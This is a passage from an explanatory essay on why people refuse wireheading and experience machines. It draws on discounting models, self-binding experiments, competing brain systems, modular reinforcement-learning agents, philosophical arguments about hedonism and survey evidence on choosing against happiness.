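| One step before it | 10/2 = 5 | 18/3 = 6 | Larger |
| When it is available | 10/1 = 10 | 18/2 = 9 | Smaller |

She prefers the larger reward until a quarter of a step before the smaller one arrives, then switches to the smaller one because of the shape of the curve. Five steps away, the extra step of waiting raises the divisor only from 6 to 7, but once the smaller reward is available, it raises the divisor from 1 to 2, which halves the value.

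Economists usually assume a different formula, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction. If the fraction is one half, the smaller reward is worth more when it is available immediately (10 against 9) and also when it is five steps away (0.31 against 0.28). A person who discounts like this never changes her mind just because time has passed.

If the smaller reward is a dose of heroin and the larger one is keeping her job, the first formula describes someone who sincerely promises on Monday not to take the heroin and takes it on Friday. The same formula explains both the promise and the breaking of it, without dividing her into a sensible part and an impulsive part.

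The discounting formula is less helpful for an ideal wire. Suppose the wire gives her a reward of 10 at every step from the moment she turns it on, while ordinary life gives her 6. She then prefers the wire however far in advance she chooses, and never has a reason to refuse. Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doers would both choose the wire, because the planner's preferences depend only on how much the doers enjoy themselves. She would refuse only if the wire would destroy a later reward that she values more than what the wire gives her, such as seeing her daughter grow up. But then she refuses because of her daughter, and discounting only explains why she might give in.

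### People who tie their own hands

People who foresee that they will give in should sometimes risk some harm to prevent it. Some problem drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter to, for example, a licensing board, confessing to their drug use. The clinic would send the letter if they failed a drug test.

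In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported an experiment in which they offered some smokers in the Philippines a savings account that paid no interest. Smokers got their money back if they passed a nicotine test after six months, and otherwise it went to charity. About 11 per cent of those offered an account opened one. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and surprise tests after a year showed a similar difference. If the offer helped only those who opened an account, more than a quarter of them stopped smoking because of the account.

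Someone who simply wanted to stop would gain nothing from risking her savings, so these smokers must have expected to be tempted. Portenoy's patient did something similar when she asked her family to limit her use of her stimulator. However, all these people had already felt what they were trying to resist. Self-binding is good evidence of conflict in people who have used a drug or a wire, but it doesn't show that people who have never had a wire are in conflict about it.

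Researchers could test for conflicting preferences by asking people who refuse the wire whether they would pay never to be offered it. They would have a reason to pay if they suspected they would give in, but not if they simply didn't want it.

Self-binding doesn't require a conscious part that controls speech, since pigeons do it. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between eating grain for two seconds immediately and eating it for four seconds after a four-second wait. The birds nearly always took the smaller reward. But when they could choose well in advance, they often pecked a key that would later offer them only the larger one.

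### Competing systems in the brain

Neuroscientists also have reasons to think that more than one system controls behaviour. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has a model-based system, which predicts the outcomes of actions, and a model-free system, which relies on stored values. In their theory, the system with the more certain estimate controls what the animal does.

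Their theory explains a puzzling result with rats. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats that have had a little training stop pressing, but rats that have had a lot carry on, because their model-free system assigns pressing a high value with very little uncertainty, and that value doesn't reflect the illness. Simulated model-free learners make similar mistakes. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, they stayed around the same part of a maze after a barrier had blocked their usual route, and often failed to reach the goal.

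These two systems differ from Wei Dai's subagents, which have different goals. Both systems estimate how much reward an action will bring, and they conflict when their estimates disagree. The model-free system also has no stored value for a wire that a person has never used, so it can't be a hidden part of her that wants one. After months of use, it could keep her pressing the switch even while her model-based system predicted that she would lose her job. Research that Sotala cites suggests that stress and urgency make people more likely to act from habit, which may be why people often relapse when life is going badly.

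In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues looked for separate brain systems in people choosing between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Areas closely connected with the dopamine system became more active when one of the certificates was available that day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and when they were relatively more active, people tended to choose the later certificate. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one both influence such choices.

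Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher disputed this in 2007. Participants in their experiment always chose between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. If the supposedly impatient areas responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should have stayed the same, because the $20 never changed. Instead, the activity rose and fell with how much each person valued the delayed sum, as estimated from that person's choices. McClure's participants may have shown more activity for same-day certificates just because they valued them more.

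This is strong evidence against the idea that part of the brain values only immediate rewards. Kable and Glimcher also reported in 2010 that people were about as impatient when both sums were at least 60 days away as when one was available immediately, although the discounting formula predicts more patience when both are delayed. Other experiments have found the preference reversals that the formula predicts, so it is not clear how common they are.

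A study by Bernd Figner and colleagues, also from 2010, gives some support to a weaker kind of division. They used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left side of people's prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. Valuing an option and holding back from it seem to depend partly on different processes. If so, a failure to hold back would not mean that someone had a second set of desires.

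### Learners built from separate modules

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of a simulated creature that moves around a grid to collect four resources. Its internal level of each resource falls steadily, and it tries to keep all four levels near a target of 5. One version learns from a single reward that combines the four needs. The other has a separate module, or subagent, for each need. Each module learns from its own reward and gives every possible move a value, and the creature takes the move with the highest total.

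The modular learner did better than the ordinary one, though both had about the same number of adjustable parameters. It hardly needed to try moves at random, probably because a module whose preferred move is not chosen still ends up in new places and learns from them. Halfway through the run, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20. The ordinary learner then managed the other three needs badly and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner was barely affected.

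In a follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), the modular learners also coped well as the number of needs increased. Dulberg and colleagues suggested that this may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the modules as subagents that compete when the learner selects an action. The simulations make it more plausible that evolution would produce a divided mind but can't establish that it did.

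None of these learners ever encountered wireheading, but it is easy to work out what adding up the modules' values would imply about it. Suppose a person has three modules, and each has learned how much reward it gets from the following lives.

| Life | Pleasure | Food | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Wire to the pleasure module | 9 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Stronger wire to the pleasure module | 15 | −3 | −4 | 8 |
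| Wire to all three modules | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

She refuses the first wire because the food and company modules together outweigh the pleasure module. She accepts the second because its current is strong enough for the pleasure module to outweigh the other two. If the modules voted instead, she would refuse both wires by two to one, so her answer depends on how her mind combines their preferences. She accepts the third wire under either method, since every module gains. The wire muflax asked about is like the third one, because it goes to all the reward circuitry. Conflict between reward-seeking parts therefore can't explain why people refuse that wire, though it can explain why they refuse one that satisfies only some of the parts.

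### Which part is the real person

Suppose someone's conscious part does refuse the wire while an unconscious part wants it. The defender of the paperclip example accused muflax of siding with the unconscious part, and suggested siding with the conscious part instead because it is the one that has felt experiences.

muflax replied that unconscious processes may have whatever he meant by felt experience, and that nobody knows that a skull contains exactly one conscious mind. muflax tried to explain even akrasia with a single agent. A student who watches cat videos all day says that he wanted to study but somehow couldn't stop. muflax thinks he was just avoiding boredom, and that "akrasia" is a nicer story. But muflax also described parts that don't get their needs met and so "veto everything", which sounds very like the conflicting agents that the reply was supposed to replace.

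muflax thought that the unconscious parts might see wireheading as a good solution if they were clever enough to understand it. But a part that clever might also understand what it would lose, and there is no reason to assume that it would still care only about reward.

Wei Dai considered three answers to the question of whose preferences count. The first treats the unconscious goals as the person's real ones and the conscious goals as mere means to them. The second counts only the conscious part, which is in charge from day to day. But a man who loved number theory last year may love politics now, so this answer depends on when someone asks him. One reader replied that such accidents of timing don't matter, since people fall in love partly by accident and still want the person they love, even on reflection. The third answer is a compromise between the conscious and unconscious parts.

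In Wei Dai's own model, all three answers lead to refusal, because wireheading would frustrate the unconscious part's goals and the conscious part has acquired an aversion to it. The choice of answer matters only if the unconscious part wants reward for its own sake, as muflax supposed.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different test in 1971, asking which of a person's desires she wants to act on. One of his examples is an addict who wants his drug but also wants to stop taking it, and who wants to act on the second desire. If he takes the drug anyway, he feels the craving has moved him against his will. A second addict endorses the same craving and would try to renew it if it faded. A third acts on whichever desire is stronger and doesn't care which. Frankfurt called him a wanton and thought he lacked something essential to being a person.

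Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but does not want to take it. Similarly, a woman might be curious about what it is like to long for a wire and still want to refuse one. By Frankfurt's test, the refusal is hers if she wants her other desires to determine what she does, regardless of what a simpler part of her brain would drive her to do if she had a switch.

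In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, and could conflict with others of the same kind. Frankfurt had not explained why it should count as what the whole person wants. Wei Dai's model illustrates the objection, because an unconscious part that can create an aversion to wires could also create the wish to act on that aversion. The test can also give different results at different times. A woman who now wants her refusal to prevail might, after a month of stimulation, endorse her craving as the addict does.

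Frankfurt's test is still more useful than asking which part is conscious, because people can report which desire they want to act on, and this preference affects what they do. For example, smokers who risk their savings to quit show that they want to act on their desire to stop smoking.

### When talking about subagents explains something

Plato argued that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have more than one part to his soul, because the same thing can't both want to drink and be against it in the same respect at the same time. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* notes that this argument is hard to judge without a theory of what a self is. The self might emerge from mental processes or underlie them. One of Alexander's readers, who had experienced akrasia herself, thought it showed only that "sometimes I'm conflicted".

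If someone's temptation is the only evidence that a part of them wants the wire, calling the temptation a subagent adds nothing. Another of Alexander's readers compared his model to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to make their theory fit the planets' movements. Alexander replied that he knew of no other model meant to explain all of mental conflict, including the difficult parts.

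Alexander later doubted that the unconscious has preferences. He feels an urge to eat a cookie when it is in front of him, but he would have no urge to press a button that sent one from the shop straight to his stomach. He would also happily press a button that removed the urge. He concluded that the urge is a tendency to react to cookies, unlike a child's ambition to be an astronaut, which the child would refuse to give up. A reader objected that someone who wants heroin will invent new ways of getting it, which looks like more than a reaction. But the reader admitted that he would be glad to be rid of such a desire and would consider the problem solved.

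The language of subagents can also be useful in practice. A teacher of reasoning workshops often meets people who complain that some stupid part of them won't work harder. He asks them to imagine that this part is intelligent and has a point, and some of them realise that they hate their jobs. A critic of Sotala's model replied that asking these people what they feel when they picture themselves working harder could reveal the same thing. The critic also thought that some behaviour has no sensible goal behind it. For example, someone who feels guilty about not working may avoid thinking about work because the thought makes him feel bad, and so do even less.

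A model with subagents explains more when it predicts behaviour that a single set of preferences could not produce. *Selection processes for subagents* gives the example of a financial market in which people trade only if nobody involved ends up worse off. The result depends on who owned what at the start, and in general no single set of preferences describes the market's behaviour as a whole.

Suppose that a woman wants both pleasure and company, and refuses any change that would give her less of either. Ordinary life scores 3 for pleasure and 8 for company, while life on the wire scores 10 and 0. If she starts in ordinary life, she refuses the wire because she would lose company. If she starts on the wire, she refuses to leave because she would lose pleasure. No fixed ranking of the two lives would lead her to refuse both changes, yet some people seem to respond to the experience machine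 in this way.

Status quo bias predicts the same two refusals, so they don't settle which explanation is right. The explanations make different predictions about changes that benefit both parts, such as a wire she could use without giving up any time with her friends. She should accept that wire at once if her parts can only block what harms them, but still hesitate if she dislikes change.

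## Refusal as a sincere preference about the world

Someone who refuses wireheading usually says that she cares about things it would take from her, such as her friends, her work or the chance to see her daughter grow up. The simplest explanation is that she is right, and that she refuses because she wants these things for their own sake and would lose them.

This claim about what moves people conflicts with psychological hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain ever move anyone, but not with prudential hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person. Buscicchi notes that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham held both views, but they are separable. In a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp defends prudential hedonism while accepting that people may pursue goals other than pleasure. A hedonist of this kind can think that everyone who refuses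 a wire is sincere but mistaken.

### Why stay out of the tank

One of Nozick's three reasons for refusing his machine is that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. He added that in some cases they want the experience only because they first want to do the thing. For example, a woman may want to feel what it is like to stand on a summit because she wants to climb the mountain.

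People also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines its user to a world that other people designed, without contact with any deeper reality. Nozick thought this explained why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach a deeper reality.

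Nozick then imagined a machine that turns its user into any sort of person they want to be, and another that produces any result they want in the world. He thought people would still object to having machines live their lives for them, and concluded that they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

The first two reasons apply to a wire at least as strongly as to the machine, since a wirehead does not even have the illusion of doing anything. The third applies less well, because a wire does not show her a false world. This may partly explain why more people accept an experience pill than an experience machine.

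LessWrong's founder, Yudkowsky, defended a similar view four years before the forum's argument with muflax. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalled meeting a futurist who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He would also refuse a simulated world in which he loved people who had no minds, even if he could take another pill to forget it was simulated.

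He accepted that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denied that happiness must therefore be their reason. If he takes a painkiller while writing an essay, his head stops hurting, but he may care more about finishing the essay. To reduce all motives to happiness, a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consequence anyone cares about for its own sake, not just that it plays some part in every decision.

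Yudkowsky did not think that outside things have value if no one experiences them. He would not value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures in a locked room. A discovery has its full value only if someone makes it and someone enjoys it. One reading is that the values of joy and discovery multiply. Suppose a scientist's work scores 5 for joy and 5 for discovery, which makes 25, while the pill scores 10 for joy and 0 for discovery, which makes 0. A stronger pill would still score 0. If the values were added instead, her work and the pill would tie at 10, and a slightly stronger pill would win. Yudkowsky also valued not having a headache, so he presumably counted some feelings on their own, and multiplication can't explain all of his values.

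One of his readers thought that if a person values something that others don't, "it must make him happy to value that", so happiness is always the final reason. This makes hedonism true by definition. If "happiness" covers whatever a person ultimately wants, then a mother who wants her son to recover is happy, in this sense, only if he recovers, and a wire can't make him recover. To make the wire attractive, a hedonist has to use "happiness" to mean a feeling, and then it is an open question whether people want anything else.

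### What the split between wanting and liking proves

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser tried to use neuroscience to settle whether people want anything besides pleasure. He conceded that people can misread their own desires when they think about a pleasure machine, so he also cited evidence that the brain produces wanting and liking separately. If people can want something without enjoying it more, he argued, pleasure can't be all they want.

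Muehlhauser's argument works against the claim that pleasure alone drives behaviour, but it doesn't establish what else people want. One of his readers objected that they may just want a "dopamine hit" as well as pleasure. His conclusion requires them to want things like a trip to Costa Rica or success for the people they love. The table compares these possibilities.

| What people ultimately want | Wire that produces only pleasure | Wire to all the reward circuitry | Help for a daughter that they will never hear about |
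|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Accept | Accept | Indifferent |
| Pleasure and other reward signals | May refuse | Accept | Indifferent |
| Things in the world as well as feelings | May refuse | May refuse | Care |

Refusing the first wire doesn't distinguish the second possibility from the third. Muehlhauser's machine supplies pleasure, so people might refuse it because it leaves out some other signal that muflax's wire would include.

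However, probably few people want dopamine for its own sake. Hunger is a state of the brain, but a hungry man wants bread, and more hunger would not make him better off. Similarly, the dopamine signal seems to be part of wanting something rather than the thing wanted. There are exceptions, such as a gambler who may enjoy the anticipation more than the money, but his enjoyment is again a case of liking.

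The laboratory evidence also leaves a gap in Muehlhauser's argument, because it shows that pleasure and motivation can separate but not that people who refuse a wire are moved by concern for the world. A smoker who craves a cigarette he won't enjoy clearly wants it without liking it, but he may be glad to lose the craving, and it isn't much like a father's wish for his children to do well.

The last column of the table is a better test. People make wills and buy life insurance, although they won't be there to see the benefit. A hedonist can answer that they enjoy knowing now that their family will be secure. They surely do, but they would hardly enjoy it if they didn't care what happened to their family. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made this point about pleasure in general. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, from whom Yudkowsky took his point about consequences, replied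 that Butler's point doesn't refute hedonism. People might enjoy food only because they want it, and still want it only because they expect to enjoy it.

### Whether the account costs too much

muflax had a more general objection, that concern for the world is a "fairly expensive hypothesis" when signalling and bad introspection could explain the refusals. muflax added that economists' models with complex calculations predict behaviour badly, while simpler models from behavioural economics do much better.

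Preferences about the world require little extra, because anyone who plans already needs a model of the world, and reinforcement can attach values to what is in it. One participant in the discussion said he had used the concept of a real world since he learned to play peek-a-boo.

The signalling explanation isn't simple either. If someone refuses a wire because of how accepting it would look, some part of their mind has to predict what other people would think and care about the result, which already requires a model of the world with values attached to it. muflax's account must also assume a hidden wish for reward and explain why people who have it don't notice it.

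The appeal to economics doesn't help muflax much. Behavioural economists have shown that people calculate inconsistently, for example by demanding more money to give up a mug than they would have paid for it, but not that people care only about the feelings the mug gives them.

muflax also asked why people react so strongly. Offer a wire to a machine that wants paperclips, muflax argued, and it would turn it down as calmly as an offer of staples, whereas people are often horrified. But if the wire stopped the machine from working, it would lose all the paperclips it could have made, so it should resist as hard as it could. By the same reasoning, a woman who cares about her family would not regard a permanent wire as a matter of indifference.

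If she also cares about pleasure, she may refuse every wire because there is a limit to how much pleasure can count, as the participant who mentioned peek-a-boo suggested. Suppose an amount of pleasure p is worth

10p / (p + 10)

to her. Ordinary life gives her 5 units of pleasure, worth about 3.3, and the rest of her life is worth 8, which makes 11.3. A wire that gives her 1,000 units is worth only 9.9, and no wire can reach 10. She would accept a strong enough wire only if the rest of her life were worth less than about 6.7. muflax agreed that people probably have a limit of this kind, and admitted to having dismissed such models too easily.

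So the sincere account needs few assumptions beyond those shared by every other account. That is a reason not to be sceptical of it at the outset, but it isn't evidence that the account is true.

### Arguments from where the desire came from

One critic compared Yudkowsky to someone dying of a curable disease who refuses antibiotics to keep her body natural. On this view, he has mistaken discovery, which is a means to happiness, for an end. Philosophers have developed this kind of debunking argument in more detail.

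Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, used it to defend hedonism about well-being. His argument has roughly these steps.

1. People refuse the experience machine because they want to stay in contact with reality.
2. They acquired this desire because contact with reality usually brought them happiness, while deception usually ended in suffering.
3. If the desire exists because of happiness, having it is no evidence that contact with reality is good for people apart from the happiness it brings.
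4. The refusals are therefore no evidence against hedonism about well-being.

In the first step, Silverstein concedes everything the sincere account needs. He considers whether people refuse only because they worry that the machine will break down, and answers that most still refuse when they imagine one that works. He also considers whether they refuse because they dread the moments between deciding and connecting. Like Nozick, he replies that if people cared only about how they felt, they would not give up a lifetime of happiness to avoid a few bad moments.

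His second step is a plausible psychological claim, but nobody has properly tested it. If it is right, people who have often been happier for being deceived should care less about reality than others do. It also has to explain why people want painful truths. A man may insist on knowing whether his wife is having an affair, although he expects to be miserable if she is. Perhaps he has learned a general rule from cases where knowing helped, and applies it where knowing doesn't help.

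The argument depends mostly on its third step. Silverstein complains that Nozick moves too easily between two senses of "matter". If it matters to someone whether it rains today, she merely has a hope that depends on the weather. If someone says that philosophy is all that matters in life, he may mean that nothing else is good for people. The refusals show that reality matters to people in the first sense, but Silverstein denies that they show it matters in the second. Kawall asks a related question, whether a theory of well-being based only on mental states can accommodate deep commitments, which people would not voluntarily abandon.

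In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) looks to evolution instead of personal experience. *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) discusses a book Crisp published at about the same time and describes how he uses the evolution of values to cast doubt on accomplishment and authenticity.

 The argument about accomplishment goes roughly as follows.

1. People value accomplishment because ancestors who valued it did better, for example by becoming skilled hunters whom others admired and fed.
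2. Evolution would have produced this attitude whether or not accomplishment is good for anyone in itself.
3. The attitude is therefore weak evidence that accomplishment is good in itself.

A reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed a similar origin for the attachment to reality. Someone who got as much satisfaction from imagining a meal as from eating one would starve, so human brains may check whether pleasures have a real source and give more weight to those that do.

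The obvious reply is that evolution also explains why people value pleasure, since ancestors who enjoyed eating and sex left more descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits valuing accomplishment, it should discredit valuing pleasure too. A hedonist can answer that pleasure's goodness is obvious to anyone who feels it, so nobody has to trust an inherited attitude to recognize it. But this won't persuade someone who finds it equally obvious that a real friend is better than an imaginary one.

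### Whether a desire that reward produced is a desire for reward

Neither Silverstein nor Crisp needs to claim that refusers secretly want only happiness. muflax suspected something like this because reinforcement forms human minds. But a desire can be about something other than what caused it. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described a man who first went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. The man later became a rich banker and still longed for the sea, although it no longer earned him anything.

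*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) suggests how this could happen. It proposes that human values are concepts the mind forms by grouping situations that previously brought it rewards. People then value those concepts, and the situations associated with them, for their own sake. Bad feelings spread in a similar way. Someone who is afraid of snakes may avoid zoos, and later become anxious whenever a friend might suggest going to one. The definition is preliminary and covers mainly things that people like, because Sotala suspects that unwanted compulsions don't belong among a person's values.

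muflax's habit, described in *why no wireheading*, of dropping whatever turns out not to be rewarding suggests a reply. If everyone abandons goals that stop being rewarding, perhaps the goals were only ever means to reward.

However, new information affects the desire for a means differently from the desire for an end. A woman who takes the number 12 bus only to get to work stops wanting it as soon as she hears that it no longer goes there, without having to ride it first. If she wanted her friends only for the reward they bring, she should lose interest in them just as quickly on learning that a wire would bring more. Most people who refuse a wire understand that it would bring more reward, yet they don't lose interest in their friends. If reward only sustained the desire for friends without being its goal, the desire would fade slowly, over many joyless evenings with them. muflax's experience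 of dropping unrewarding activities fits both patterns.

This test isn't conclusive, because some attitudes don't change with new information. A man with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it. But he would usually be glad to lose the fear, while few parents would take a pill to stop caring about their children.

### Choosing against happiness

If people care about things other than their feelings, they should sometimes choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. In 2012 the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues published surveys of about 2,700 Americans that tested this. They asked people to imagine choosing between, for example, a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours' sleep and a job paying $140,000 that left time for only six. People said which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

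On average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions were not just random errors, because people were more likely to choose an option they thought would bring a sense of purpose, control over their lives, a happier family or higher status, even after allowing for how happy they expected it to make them.

A psychological hedonist can point to the 83 per cent, and add that imaginary choices have no consequences. Benjamin and colleagues partly answered the second point in 2014 by surveying 561 medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training posts. The students traded off features such as prestige quite differently in their rankings than in their predictions of happiness. Their rankings were closer to their predictions of life satisfaction than of happy feelings. This counts against the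 idea that people choose by feelings alone, and feelings are mainly what a wire offers. A prudential hedonist can still say that the students chose badly.

Other surveys suggest that happiness is the most popular single goal, but not the only one people choose. In 2017 Matthew Adler and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare imaginary lives. Most chose the happier life, but many preferred a healthy life to a happy one. In 2020 Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues reported a survey in nine countries that made people choose between a happy life, a meaningful one and a psychologically rich one, meaning a life full of varied and interesting experiences. Between half and 70 per cent chose the happy life, depending on the country. A hedonist can reply that people expect health to make them happy later, or that they would find a meaningful life more satisfying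 than its description suggests.

In 2018 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked more than 8,000 people a question closer to the offer of a wire, which was how much happiness and pleasure they would choose if nothing stood in the way. People in cultures that emphasise change and contradiction, many of them in Asia, chose less than others. In 2024 Kuba Krys and colleagues argued that wanting as much happiness as possible is mainly an ideal of rich Western societies. Most experience machine surveys come from those societies, so people elsewhere might refuse even more often. But some of Hornsey's participants may have chosen less because they could not imagine extreme happiness lasting, whereas the happiness from an ideal wire is supposed to last.

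### Wanting to feel bad

People sometimes seek out unpleasant feelings. The psychologist Maya Tamir and colleagues reported in 2008 that people about to play a violent, confrontational computer game were more eager to listen to angry music and recall angry memories than people about to play a peaceful one. Anger also improved performance in the confrontational game but not in the peaceful one.

This is weak evidence against hedonism, because the players may have accepted a little anger now for the pleasure of winning later. The artist in Crisp's draft is harder for hedonists to explain. She finds creative work acutely stressful but wants the experience for its own sake, rather than for a later reward, because she believes it is valuable.

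In a 2017 study of 2,324 students in eight countries, Tamir and colleagues found that about one in ten wanted to feel unpleasant emotions, such as anger or hatred, more than they did. Students whose emotions matched the ones they wanted tended to report greater well-being, even when those emotions were unpleasant. A hedonist can welcome the second finding, since people who got the bad feelings they wanted tended to be more satisfied overall. But the wish itself is hard to explain unless some people care whether their feelings suit their circumstances. A man at his brother's funeral may not want to be made cheerful, whether by a pill or by a wire in his brain.

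### Helping when it is easy to leave

All these studies leave open the possibility that people who seem to care about others are only managing their own feelings. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these motives. They had 44 women watch another woman, Elaine, apparently receive painful electric shocks, and then offered them the chance to take her place. Some believed that Elaine was very like them, which was meant to increase their empathy. Some could leave after watching two rounds, while others had to watch all ten.

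| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% offered to help | 82% offered to help |
| Elaine seemed different | 18% offered to help | 64% offered to help |

Anyone who only wanted to stop feeling distressed could do so more easily by leaving, and most women who thought Elaine was different from them did leave when they could. Most of those who felt close to her stayed and offered to take the shocks for her, as one would expect if they wanted her pain to stop.

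A hedonist can object that the participants helped to avoid the guilt they expected to feel if they left. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested a version of this objection by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt strong empathy were still willing to help. Similarly, Yudkowsky would refuse a simulated world even if a pill could make him forget that he had entered it. However, the groups were small, and taking a few shocks is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lifetime of bliss.
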